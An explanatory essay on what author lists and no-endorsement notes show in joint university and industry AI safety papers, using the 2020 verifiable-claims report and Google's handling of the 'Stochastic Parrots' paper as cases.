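# Authorship and Endorsement in AI Safety Papers Written Jointly by Universities and AI Companies

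## What an author's name vouches for, and what a signature does

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Universities and non-profit institutes do much of the research. So do frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since about 2020, people from all these places have also written papers together, some with twenty, forty or even a hundred authors. Many of these papers recommend a policy or a research programme and report no new experiments.

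People get onto author lists for different reasons, and a reader who sees only the names can't tell which reason applies to whom. The press still often reads such a list as agreement among experts. It would be worth knowing if forty people from competing companies and universities all believed the same conclusion, but their names on a paper don't show that they do.

An author's name on a paper can mean at least four things. It can mean that the person did part of the work, which colleagues can check, or that they promise to help sort things out if somebody finds an error. It can also mean that they agree with the text, or that they are lending their reputation so that ministers or journalists will read it. Often only some of these are true of a given author. A doctoral student who ran the experiments did the work and answers for it, but may still dislike the policy section that a senior colleague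 added. A famous professor may agree with every word after reading the draft over a weekend, without having done any of the work.

A signatory puts their name to a finished text without claiming to have helped write it. Readers learn less about the person's work from a signature than from an author's name, and more about the person's beliefs. People who sign an open letter normally agree with it and want others to notice it, but nobody expects them to know where its facts came from. Some papers, including one from 2025 on monitoring AI reasoning, name authors and also list endorsers, who support the paper but are not authors.

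### What the rules of authorship ask for

The best-known written rules come from medicine. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets four criteria in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, and an author should meet all of them:

1. "Substantial contributions to the conception or design of the work", or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. "Drafting the work or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content".
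3. "Final approval of the version to be published".
4. "Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work", in the sense of making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Raising money, providing general supervision of a research group or polishing the language does not by itself qualify someone as an author, and people who did only that belong in the acknowledgments. The drafting criterion has become a little easier to meet. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* (Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues, 2024) gives the earlier wording, which had "revising" where the current text has "reviewing". A colleague who reads a draft closely and sends comments can now arguably meet the criterion without changing a line, which matters for papers where dozens of people sent comments. That colleague would still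 need to have contributed substantially to the design or the data.

None of the four criteria mentions agreement with the conclusions. Suppose a co-author thinks one of a paper's six recommendations goes too far. She argues against it, loses, and approves the final version because she wants the other five in print. She has met the approval criterion. She can also meet the accountability criterion, under which she must see that questions are answered but need not hold any particular view. The closest ICMJE comes to requiring belief is its advice that each author in a large group should have full confidence in the accuracy and integrity of the others' work. That standard works for measurements, since an author who thinks a number is wrong should not approve the paper, but it works much less well for recommendations, which people can reject without finding anything inaccurate in them.

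In its section on authorship, ICMJE uses the word "endorsement" only when discussing people who are not authors. Readers may think that anyone acknowledged in a paper endorses its data and conclusions, so ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from everyone acknowledged.

There is some evidence of how much co-authors can disagree about a paper they have all approved. For *The hidden research paper* (2002), Horton asked the 54 people named on ten articles in the medical journal *The Lancet* six questions about the meaning of the research, and 36 replied. An earlier summary of the project, in the Peer Review Congress' *2001 Abstracts* (2001), reported that co-authors frequently disagreed about the key findings, weaknesses and implications, and that the published articles commonly left this out. Those who had done less of the writing were more critical of the study design, and the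 articles omitted their criticism. The study was small (the earlier summary had complete answers for only five of the ten groups), and Horton picked the articles by hand. Still, these were ordinary medical papers with between two and eleven authors, and a policy paper with forty seems unlikely to represent its authors' views any better.

Another system tries only to record who did what. CRediT, the Contributor Role Taxonomy, is a list of 14 roles that became a formal US standard in 2022. According to NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*, the page of the standards body that looks after it, its makers meant it to complement traditional authorship. The roles are:

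- conceptualization, methodology, investigation, formal analysis and validation
- software, data curation, visualization and resources
- funding acquisition, project administration and supervision
- writing – original draft, and writing – review & editing

NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* define each contributor role. "Conceptualization" covers the ideas and overarching research goals, while "resources" includes supplying computing power, a likely role for an AI company in a joint project. The same page makes clear that CRediT does not determine who deserves to be an author. For example, funding acquisition is a CRediT role, but it does not make anyone an author under the ICMJE rules. CRediT also has no role for agreeing with the paper.

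ICMJE wrote its rules for medical journals. Many AI safety papers first appear on arXiv, a free server where researchers post work before peer review, and its rules are simpler. The person who submits a paper must make sure that all co-authors have consented. According to its page on *Authority Records*, arXiv also expects submitters to seek approval from their co-authors and "any other required parties", which can include a company researcher's employer. Only the submitter has to accept the terms, acting on the co-authors' behalf under the *Submission agreement*. arXiv refers disputes over who should have been an author to the submitter's institution and does not judge them itself.

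However, arXiv's moderation policy makes every author individually responsible for everything in a paper, no matter how the text was produced. In 2026 it added a penalty for failing to check text from a language model. The Decoder reported that authors face a one-year ban if a paper contains clear evidence of this, such as invented references, and that afterwards their new submissions must first pass peer review. Anyone who lends their name to a paper without reading it now takes a small risk. Some researchers worried that people might abuse the rule by falsely listing others as co-authors.

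### How common honorary authorship is

Honorary authorship means listing someone as an author who did not contribute enough to qualify. For *Who deserves credit, who receives credit?* (2026), Klempp, Tanriverdi and colleagues surveyed people with new doctorates from medical faculties in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, all of whom had built their dissertations from published journal articles. The online survey ran from December 2024 to June 2025 and received 147 usable responses. Of the respondents, 61% reported that at least one ICMJE criterion had not been met on their dissertation papers. 51% had a co-author who had no part in the design, analysis or interpretation, and 54% had one who neither wrote nor revised. Only 18% had one who never approved the final version, so approval seems to be the easiest criterion to satisfy and therefore the least informative.

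The 61% is a share of respondents, so the share of names on those papers that were honorary would be lower. Klempp and colleagues counted only a definite "yes" as a violation, which lowers the figure, but their recruitment may have raised it. They found people through mailing lists, social media and graduation ceremonies, so nobody knows how many ignored the invitation, and graduates with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. A junior researcher also doesn't see all of a senior co-author's work.

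The wording of the question also greatly affects the results. Meursinge Reynders and colleagues pooled 19 health sciences surveys, each asking about one specific paper. When researchers judged for themselves whether a co-author had contributed too little, 26% said yes. When they had the ICMJE criteria to refer to, 18% did. The figure was 51% when researchers described what each co-author had done and the surveyors checked their answers against the criteria. The team rated its confidence in all these survey results as low or critically low. Questions about a whole career give higher numbers still. *Understanding of Authorship Guidelines and the Frequency of Authorship Misuse* (Qussini, Hammoudeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 70.5% of the medical researchers in Qatar who responded had encountered the practice at least once, though only 9% of those invited replied.

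None of these surveys covers AI researchers. The closest figures are for doctoral students in Europe. According to Labcompare's *Study: PhD Researchers Forced to Grant 'Guest Authorships'*, 42% of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics said they had given an authorship to a person in power, compared with 49% in medicine and 10% in law. So the problem is probably not limited to medicine.

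For long author lists, a person's position may be a better guide to whether they met authorship criteria than any overall rate. Christine Laine, Anthony Proto and Frank Davidoff studied 1,389 authors on 206 medical papers in a Peer Review Congress abstract. Based on self-reported contributions, 93% of first authors met the ICMJE criteria of the time, compared with 33% of those who were neither in the first three places nor last. On a paper with forty authors, 36 are in that second group.

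Niklas Juth and Nils Hansson, two of the researchers behind the German survey, say that a name on an article should not be "a courtesy, a favour, or a strategic gesture" (quoted in Holm Bodin, 2026, *New study on authorship practices*). That seems right for a report of an experiment. A policy paper is a harder case, because getting it noticed is often part of its purpose, and everyone involved may know that.

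### Notes that authors attach

Some authors add a note to prevent misreadings. The most useful kind for judging work is the contribution statement, which sets out who did which part. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed standards to keep AI systems from stating falsehoods. Seven of its eight authors were at Oxford and one, William Saunders, was at OpenAI. An appendix gives a principal author for each section: Owen Cotton-Barratt for the executive summary and the sections on governance and implications, Owain Evans for the one on developing truthful systems, Lukas Finnveden for two sections and Adam Bales for one. The other four authors, including Saunders, "contributed significant ideas". The appendix thus shows that OpenAI's employee did not draft the governance proposals, which a reader might otherwise assume from seeing the company on the front page. The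 order of names could also mislead, since Evans comes before Cotton-Barratt only because the two contributed equally and chose reverse alphabetical order.

Graded marks serve the same purpose less precisely. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo that reached arXiv in January 2026, has thirty authors. Symbols beside the names identify four primary authors, who did most to shape the paper, including the senior author. Five more people are main co-authors and the other 21 are secondary co-authors. One main co-author and one secondary co-author are Google DeepMind employees. The distinction between an author and a helpful reader was evidently small, because the memo also thanks one of the thirty for feedback.

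The memo also carries a no-endorsement note, as did the 2020 report on verifiable claims. Because there are so many authors, according to the note, authorship "does not imply agreement with every recommendation". Any of the thirty may therefore disagree with any of the recommendations. One proposal is to bring the leading AI labs into the core track of future summits, and readers can't tell whether the two Google DeepMind authors or the academics supported it. The note is honest, but it removes most of the evidence of agreement that the author list might have supplied. Under arXiv's rule on responsibility, all thirty still answer for recommendations that some of them may reject.

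An affiliation disclaimer separates a paper's views from those of its contributors' employers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was written at the request of the state's governor. Its front page states that organisations are listed for identification only and that the work does not represent the positions of the contributors' institutions. It sorts 23 people into co-leads, lead writers, senior advisors and a writing and editing group, whose contributions ranged from first drafts to editorial review and the analysis of feedback. All 23 gave universities or a think tank as their affiliation, so here the disclaimer protects those institutions. When a frontier lab's employee uses the same disclaimer, it means that the company has not adopted the paper's view, though the company may or may not have read the paper before publication.

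### Five questions for any long author list

1. **Who did what?** A contribution statement answers this best, and marks or tiers give a rough answer. Without either, the names in the middle of a long list are weak evidence that those people did much of the work.

2. **What do the authors write about agreement?** A no-endorsement note limits what anyone can infer. If there is no note, the question stays open, because neither ICMJE nor arXiv requires authors to agree with everything they publish.

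3. **How did the organisers recruit people?** If they invited colleagues whom they knew to be sympathetic, then forty names show that forty such people exist. It would help to know who declined, but papers seldom include that.

4. **What did employers have to approve?** Publication approval is an employer's review of a paper or statement before staff may publish or sign it. It may have kept some people off the list, and authors may have softened sentences to get others through. Medicine has a related worry about the companies that pay for research: among the changes that ICMJE (2026) lists for its January edition is new guidance on sponsor agreements and academic freedom.

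5. **How specific are the claims that everyone accepts?** Thirty people can agree that AI summits are useful at almost no cost to themselves. The summit memo also proposes that countries bid for the right to host, with the choice final two years ahead, and thirty names firmly behind that would tell a government a good deal more.

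## The 2020 report on verifiable claims: 59 authors and a note that they need not agree

In April 2020, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which made ten recommendations for helping outsiders check what AI developers claim about the safety, security, fairness and privacy of their systems. These included independent audits, payments to people who find bias in a system ("bias bounties") and more public funding for academics' computing. The report has 59 authors, including employees of OpenAI and Google. According to a note on the first page, most of them need not agree with all of it.

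### What the authors commit themselves to

The note defines the listed authors as people who contributed "substantive ideas and/or work". Contributions include writing, research or review "for one or more sections", so reviewing a single section could be enough, which is less than medical journals require. Some authors also contributed at a workshop in April 2019 or through "ongoing discussions". The note includes a disclaimer that, except for the corresponding authors, "inclusion as author does not imply endorsement of all aspects of the report".

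The five corresponding authors contributed equally. Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger were at OpenAI, and Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield were at the University of Cambridge. Jasmine Wang listed two institutions in Montreal but did part of the work while at OpenAI. The five never state outright that they endorse the whole report, but the note's exception for them implies that they do. A reader can reasonably hold them to that endorsement, which the other 54 authors have not given.

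After the first five, the names appear "roughly in order of contribution", which puts Yoshua Bengio 58th of 59. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, had recently shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and was probably the best-known person on the list. A reader who knows the rule will conclude that he did less than almost anyone else, so his fame is less likely to mislead. But the order doesn't show whether he reviewed a section closely, only had a few conversations, or did something else.

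The ranking isn't very exact either. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge centre where Avin and Belfield worked, announced the report on a web page titled *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms*. That page lists Shagun Sodhani 34th and David Krueger 52nd, while the report lists Krueger 34th and Sodhani 53rd. The page also puts Bengio last. In many sciences the last place goes to the senior researcher who supervised the work, so anyone who saw only the web page could think Bengio led the project.

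### Where the authors worked

The first page lists 30 institutions. This table counts each author once, under the first institution beside their name.

| Type of institution | Authors | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and their research centres | 31 | Oxford 10, Cambridge 6, Mila and the Montreal universities 6, Stanford 4, five others with 1 each |
| OpenAI | 10 | |
| Google | 5 | Google Research 4, Google Brain 1 |
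| Other companies | 3 | Intel, Adelard and Remedy.AI, with 1 each |
| Think tanks and other non-profits | 10 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology 4, Partnership on AI 3, Center for a New American Security 2, RAND 1 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology is a think tank inside Georgetown University, and counting its four authors as academics would bring the academic total to 35. Three people list a second institution of a different type: Gillian Hadfield (OpenAI and the University of Toronto), Brian Tse (Oxford and the Partnership on AI) and Adrian Weller (Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute). Wang counts as an academic here despite time spent at OpenAI. However these people are classified, more than half of the authors were academics and about a quarter worked for OpenAI or Google.

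OpenAI is more heavily represented among the five who endorse the whole text, since two were its employees and Wang had been there for part of the work. None of the five came from Google or a think tank.

### From a workshop to an author list

According to an appendix, Brundage and colleagues began the report with a white paper that set out several dimensions of trust in AI development. They then brought experts on those dimensions to a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, which thirty-five people attended. They acknowledge that the group was narrow. For example, fewer than a third were women, and people of colour were under-represented.

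Some participants then chose to help with the writing. Of the 35 participants, 14 are also listed as authors, including Brundage and Avin but none of the other three corresponding authors. Brundage and colleagues don't explain why the other 21, among them the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Dawn Song, are not listed. They may have disagreed with the text, been too busy, or not been invited.

The other 45 authors, three quarters of the total, were not at the workshop. After the first round of writing and editing, the corresponding authors tried to bring in people with "complementary expertise". They don't say how they found these people or whether anyone refused. Partnership on AI's *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development* reports that Jingying Yang, a programme lead at the non-profit and the report's eighth author, helped to broaden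 participation and host the first workshop.

The drafting was "semi-modular", meaning that experts wrote the subsections on mechanisms they knew about. The text then changed substantially, partly in response to comments and partly because the subject narrowed from trust in AI development to checking claims. A specialist could therefore have drafted two pages on secure chips, seen others revise them, and contributed nothing else. External reviewers commented on particular portions, but the report as a whole had no formal peer review.

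In the appendix, Brundage and colleagues add that with so many people and topics, "it was difficult to ensure that all authors were fully supportive of all content". Some of them, then, may have read a recommendation and disliked it. This is a different reason from the one on the first page, where people don't vouch for everything because they worked on only part of the report. Brundage and colleagues mention no vote on the recommendations and no final round in which an author could record a dissent.

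Some of the report's wording probably changed late. CSER described a 72-page report by 58 experts, while the published version has 80 pages and 59 authors. CSER and the Partnership on AI both described the tenth recommendation as computing support for academia and civil society, but in the published version the money goes only to academics. Both organisations most likely worked from an earlier draft. The change is small, but it affects who would receive public funds, and the appendix doesn't show how many of the 59 authors knew about it.

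### Authors and people thanked

The acknowledgements thank the workshop participants and 41 named people who gave "valuable input on earlier versions". Six of the 41 had also taken part in the workshop but did not become authors. They include Christiano and Chris Olah, a leading researcher on how neural networks work inside.

The report gives no threshold for being listed as an author rather than in the acknowledgements. Reviewing one section could make someone an author, while giving input on a draft could earn only an acknowledgement. The authors presumably did more, on average, than the people acknowledged.

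The two groups also have similar disclaimers. Of those thanked, "none of these people necessarily endorses the content of the report". The 54 authors may not endorse "all aspects" of it, which weakly suggests that they agree with much of it. But a reader can't tell whether Bengio or Olah supported bias bounties from the fact that only one of them is an author.

### What the note makes possible, and what it costs

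There is a good case for the note. The report covers encryption and antitrust law, and very few people can judge both. If every author had needed to vouch for every page, the corresponding authors would have had to drop most of the specialists or move them to the acknowledgements, where they would get less credit for their work. The note also let a company employee help with one section without endorsing a recommendation elsewhere that her employer disliked. Finally, project leaders who can't confirm that all 59 authors agree ought to tell readers.

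This freedom doesn't seem to have produced bolder proposals, even though no single author needed to have a veto. The first recommendation is for a coalition to create a task force to research options for auditing. Others are for developers to pilot bounties, share more information about incidents and support research. Most of the authors would probably have accepted most of these recommendations if asked about each one. If so, the note hides their agreement and brought the report little benefit.

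Readers therefore can't attribute any particular recommendation to most of the authors. The first page identifies five supporters for each of the ten recommendations, but anywhere from none to all of the other 54 authors could support a given one. This matters most for authors at the companies. Six of the recommendations ask AI developers or labs to act, for example by running exercises in which a "red team" attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and a regulator would want to know whether people at those companies think the proposals are workable. Fifteen authors worked at OpenAI or Google, but only two of them, Brundage and Krueger, are on record as supporting all six, and neither worked at Google.

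The report also lacks a contribution statement, which would help readers judge passages that discuss some authors' employers. One appendix describes at length Project Oak, Google's system for enforcing rules on the use of data. A footnote gives the safety consultancy Adelard as an example of a body that could provide technical oversight of AI developers. Five authors worked at Google and one, Heidy Khlaaf, at Adelard. They may have written these passages because they knew the subjects best, which would not be improper, but readers would want to know. Brundage and colleagues promise footnotes on attribution "where appropriate". One credits JB Rubinovitz, the 21st author, with earlier work on bias bounties. Two others mention the expertise or backgrounds of "the authors who contributed" to a subsection, without naming them.

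Both problems were easy to solve. Because experts drafted the subsections separately, the corresponding authors must have known roughly who wrote what, and a list of section authors, like the one in *Truthful AI* the following year, would have taken half a page. They could also have asked each author to tick the recommendations they supported. Some employees might then have needed their company's permission to tick anything, which may be one reason this practice is rare.

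### How others described the authors

The note hardly appeared outside the report. CSER's announcement opened by describing the report as "jointly authored" by 58 experts, and listed audits, red teams, bounties and incident sharing as things "the authors call for". Two of the five corresponding authors worked at CSER, and the announcement quotes one of them, so this wording was not a rushed journalist's mistake.

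VentureBeat opened its article *AI researchers propose bias bounties to put ethics principles into practice* by reporting that researchers from Google Brain, Intel, OpenAI and other top labs had "joined forces". Those three employers account for 12 of the 59 authors, with 10 from OpenAI and one each from Google Brain and Intel. VentureBeat credited the proposals to "the authors" throughout and never mentioned the note. It also called the people at the workshop "representatives" of academia, industry labs and civil society, which suggests that they were there to speak for their organisations.

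Other outlets followed the same pattern. Silicon Republic's *Experts suggest 'bias bounties' could improve AI ethics* (2020) repeated VentureBeat's description of the authors. International Institute of Communications' *'Bias bounty' suggested to combat AI discrimination* (2020) summarised a *Financial Times* story about "a group of prominent AI researchers" and named the Alan Turing Institute among the institutions involved. The institute appears on the author list once, as Weller's second affiliation. The newsletter Dynamically Typed's *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* called the authors "a large coalition of big-name ML researchers and institutions".

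Global Government Forum's *AI experts call for 'bias bounties' to boost ethics scrutiny* (2020) reached civil servants, the readers most likely to act on the recommendations. It credited AI specialists from 30 organisations and omitted the note. It mostly attributed the proposals to "the paper", which is safer than attributing them to everyone on the list, but one caption attributed the bounty recommendation to "experts".

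These accounts relied on the employers' names for authority more than on famous individuals. VentureBeat named one author, Rubinovitz, and Global Government Forum named none. The 2020 note contains no affiliation disclaimer. The organisations themselves made it even less clear whether the report represented its individual authors or their employers. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, described *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* as a collaboration of a large number of organisations. OpenAI's *Improving verifiability* referred to "we and our co-authors" and said the company would look to adopt several of the mechanisms, without saying which. It did refer readers to the report for "relevant caveats about our findings".

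Names also get dropped when long author lists are shortened. GovAI's publications page gives only eleven names for the report by Brundage and colleagues, with ellipses for the rest. It omits Wang, Belfield and Krueger, three of the five who endorse everything in the report, but keeps the 59th author, Markus Anderljung. A more accurate short description would have been "five researchers, with contributions from 54 others".

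### Similar notes in later papers

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) had used a narrower disclaimer in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They listed 26 authors in order of contribution and warned only that workshop participants did not necessarily endorse all the findings. In 2020, Brundage and Avin extended the warning to most of the authors.

Three years later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made no exception for its corresponding authors. Under its note, none of the 24 authors necessarily endorses every claim, "given the size of the group", so nobody is on record as endorsing the whole paper. The paper also includes an affiliation disclaimer. Contributions could include giving detailed feedback or taking part in a workshop on a draft. Symbols mark six people who contributed significantly, and distinguish those who did writing and research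 from those who edited and gave detailed input. The other 18 are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't show who did more.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, used much the same note for 19 authors, again with no exception and with a disclaimer for employers. They went back to listing authors in approximate order of contribution, with Bengio 18th. More helpfully, before listing twelve possible policy mechanisms, they warned that they disagreed considerably about which ones, if any, were worth adopting. Readers can learn from this warning that the disagreement is real and roughly what it is about, which they can't learn from a general note on the first page.

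The wording seems to have spread through shared authors, since Brundage, Anderljung and Cullen O'Keefe co-wrote the 2020 report and both of these papers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how neural networks compute their outputs, shares no authors with the 2020 report and has a quite different note. According to the note, the review is "a synthesis of their views by Apollo Research", a safety research organisation, on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences, and does not necessarily reflect the views of "any individual author" or their institutions. Read literally, this includes even the lead author. Not knowing who endorses the claims matters less here than in a policy paper, because a specialist can check whether a technical problem is still open without knowing who believes it.

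In 2026 Brundage, who had by then left OpenAI, returned to the subject of the 2020 report's first recommendation in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper has a note very close to the 2020 one. According to the note, the listed authors contributed significant writing, research or review to one or more sections, but need not endorse all the claims, because the sections cover both factual and normative questions. The note adds an affiliation disclaimer and restores the exception for the corresponding author. Brundage is the only corresponding author, and so the only one of the 48 authors who is taken to endorse the whole argument.

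## Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper: authors told to remove their names

The organisers of the 2020 report on verifiable claims decided whom to list as authors, but sometimes an employer decides. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reviewed research on the harms of large language models, the systems that now power chatbots. Five of the seven people who worked on the paper were Google employees, and in November 2020 a Google vice president told them to withdraw it or remove their names.

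"Stochastic Parrots" is included as a comparison case. Seven people from one company and one university wrote it, and they didn't present it as the consensus of a field. The case is useful because so much of the correspondence became public, making it the best-documented example of an employer deciding whose names could appear on an AI paper.

### From approval to departure

The fullest account is Simonite (2021), *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, in *Wired*. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything about the ethics of large language models. She hadn't, and they agreed to write something together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three others from her team. They ran no experiments. The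 paper covered the energy used in training, data sets too large for anyone to check, and how easily people mistake fluent text for understanding. Google already used a large language model, BERT, in its search engine.

According to Vice, the paper went into internal review on 7 October and Google approved it the next day. VentureBeat (2020), citing a letter by Gebru's colleagues, dates the first approval to September. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, knew about the project. Tiku reports in *Google hired Timnit Gebru to be an outspoken critic of unethical AI* that Dean told Gebru on 20 October that he wanted to see a draft and would learn from it. The authors submitted the paper to a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

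On Thursday 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering, called Gebru into a video meeting at short notice. Kacholia gave her until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru asked what was wrong with the paper. Kacholia sent a list of objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, who could read it to Gebru but not give her a copy. Gebru replied on the 27th with six pages of answers and asked how the paper could be revised. The following Monday Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had either retracted it or "taken the names of the authors out of this paper", as Gebru recalled in an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020).

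On 1 December Gebru offered to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made the process more transparent in future. Otherwise she would leave, once she had time to prepare her team. The same day she emailed an internal mailing list for women and their allies, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, which she said made no difference. On 2 December Kacholia rejected her conditions and ended her employment immediately, saying that parts of her email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

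Gebru says Google fired her. In tweets quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, she wrote that she hadn't resigned and had only set conditions. Dean told staff that Google respected "her decision to resign". Both accounts agree that Gebru offered to leave later if Google refused her terms. Google then chose the date. Vice reported that California law treats an employee in that position as fired.

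### Google's reasons and the replies

Platformer published Dean's message to staff in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean complained that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google requires two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. He also said that a team from several departments then reviewed it and found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". In particular, it discussed the environmental impact of large models and raised concerns about bias, but left out later work on making the models more efficient and recent work on reducing bias.

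Gebru's colleagues answered the first complaint with figures from Google's own review system. According to their letter, most approvals came just before the deadline and 41% after it. If those figures are right, Google seldom enforced its two-week rule. They also wrote that nearly 30 colleagues had looked at the paper beforehand, and that the authors received no written feedback and no chance to revise, although the final version wasn't due for more than a month.

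The second complaint is harder to judge, because Dean may have been right that particular studies were missing. But the draft had 128 references. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports that the draft also mentioned several attempts to shrink models and measure their biases, and argued that these weren't enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and the published version has 158 references.

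Dean made a more serious criticism at a staff meeting in February 2021, when he objected to citing data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures, according to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Gebru defended the citation. An error that large would be a good reason to hold a paper back until the authors fixed it.

None of this explains the option of removing names, which Dean left out of his message to staff. Taking five people off the author list would only have kept readers from connecting the paper with Google, without adding a missing study or correcting a number. The objections Bengio read out also suggest that Google was partly worried about this connection. By Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, they included a complaint that the paper was too bleak and a claim that Google had engineered all its own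 uses of these models to avoid the problems described.

A company can reasonably worry about being associated with a paper, because readers take an employer's name as endorsement, as the press did with the 2020 report on verifiable claims. But Google could have asked for an affiliation disclaimer, which would have left all seven names on the paper.

### Seven authors, four names

The published paper lists four authors. This table compares them with the people who worked on it.

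| Person | Employer when the work began | On the published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | University of Washington | Joint first author |
| Timnit Gebru | Google | Joint first author, affiliated with Black in AI, a non-profit she co-founded |
| Angelina McMillan-Major | University of Washington | Third author |
| Margaret Mitchell | Google | Fourth author, as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether" |
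| Mark Díaz | Google | Thanked for comments |
| Ben Hutchinson | Google | Thanked for comments |
| Vinodkumar Prabhakaran | Google | Thanked for comments |

In the acknowledgements, on the last page, Bender and colleagues say that the paper is "the work of seven authors" but that some "were required by their employer to remove their names". They don't name the employer or the people. Díaz, Hutchinson and Prabhakaran appear in the next paragraph, among 26 people thanked for comments and discussion. That list also includes Bengio and Miles Brundage, the lead author of the report on verifiable claims. A reader in March 2021 could work out that three authors were missing, but not who they were.

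Even journalists who had seen the draft gave different numbers of authors. MIT Technology Review counted six, four of them at Google, while Dean wrote that Gebru had four Google co-authors. Bender (2021) resolved the discrepancy by naming all six of her collaborators in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a talk that September.

Mitchell told Reuters through her lawyer that her name was removed because of a company order. A version with the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell" was online in January 2021, while she still worked at Google. The company fired her on 19 February for moving files out of its systems, but the pseudonym stayed. Its listed affiliation, "The Aether", is probably a joke about Gebru's six-page reply, titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". People following the dispute knew who Shmitchell was, but other readers would have seen a paper with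 no Google authors, although Google employees had made up five of the original seven.

Removing names is the opposite of honorary authorship, because it hides people who did enough to qualify as authors. Bender had said that no one person or pair could have written the paper. Díaz, Hutchinson and Prabhakaran lost public credit for their work, and readers could not tell whom to ask about it.

### Who was free to publish

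Google had no such power over the university authors. Bender gave MIT Technology Review the draft in December 2020, but asked it not to name her co-authors for fear of repercussions. She had tenure, and said the affair showed the value of academic freedom. Her university publicised the paper the day it was presented, in the UW News article *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021).

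By refusing permission, a company can stop publication of a paper written entirely by its employees, but a paper with university co-authors can still appear with fewer of the employees' names on it. If all five Google employees had quietly removed their names, *Stochastic Parrots* would have appeared as a paper by a professor and her student. Readers would have taken it for criticism from outside the industry, without knowing that five people inside Google had helped write it.

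A missing name would be even harder to notice on a paper with forty authors. Dean wrote that Google reviews every paper its employees submit outside the company, so the five Google employees who co-wrote the report on verifiable claims presumably needed approval too. If Google had refused a sixth, the published list would look the same. Any such list includes only the company employees whose employers allowed them to be named, and they may be less critical of their employers than colleagues who were refused.

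### Review of wording

Google could also change what a paper said. In December 2020, Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported that Google had begun a "sensitive topics" review that year, in June according to three employees. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before working on certain subjects. Google's internal pages listed dozens of these subjects, including bias in its own services, the oil industry, China, COVID-19 and systems that recommend content. The new process supplemented the standard review, which looked for problems such as leaked trade secrets. Dave and Dastin could not establish whether Gebru's paper went through it.

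They found three papers whose authors had faced requests not to show Google's technology in a bad light:

- A senior manager told the authors of a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though without hiding the real challenges. A draft had warned that such systems could promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version instead said that they could promote accurate information and fairness, and the authors also removed all references to Google products.
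- The authors of a paper on understanding foreign languages toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.
- Another paper showed that language models can reveal personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, the authors cut a discussion of the legal risks.

Nicholas Carlini, an author of the third paper, objected in an email to hundreds of colleagues in February 2021. He wrote that lawyers had required the authors to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and to delete references to Google technology. Google told Reuters that it had no problem with the topics and had corrected legal terms that the authors had used inaccurately. That could explain why the lawyers wanted "breach" deleted, a change Carlini also mentioned, but not why they wanted "concerns" replaced.

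Edits like these weaken the text but keep every author's name on the paper, unlike Google's order in the *Stochastic Parrots* case, which removed names without changing the argument. For a joint paper, changes to the text may be worse, because wording that a company's lawyers require for its own staff is published under every author's name. Carlini's paper, for example, had twelve authors. Readers of such a paper see a complete author list and have no reason to suspect that anyone's employer chose the wording.

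The published version of the recommendation paper did not credit the Google researchers. Dave and Dastin couldn't find out why. Google may have told the researchers to remove their names, or the researchers may have chosen to remove them because they disliked the revised text.

### What Google changed in 2021

Google announced changes to its review process in February 2021. Dean told staff that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risk, and Google planned to introduce it everywhere by the end of June. Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, said most papers would need no extra vetting.

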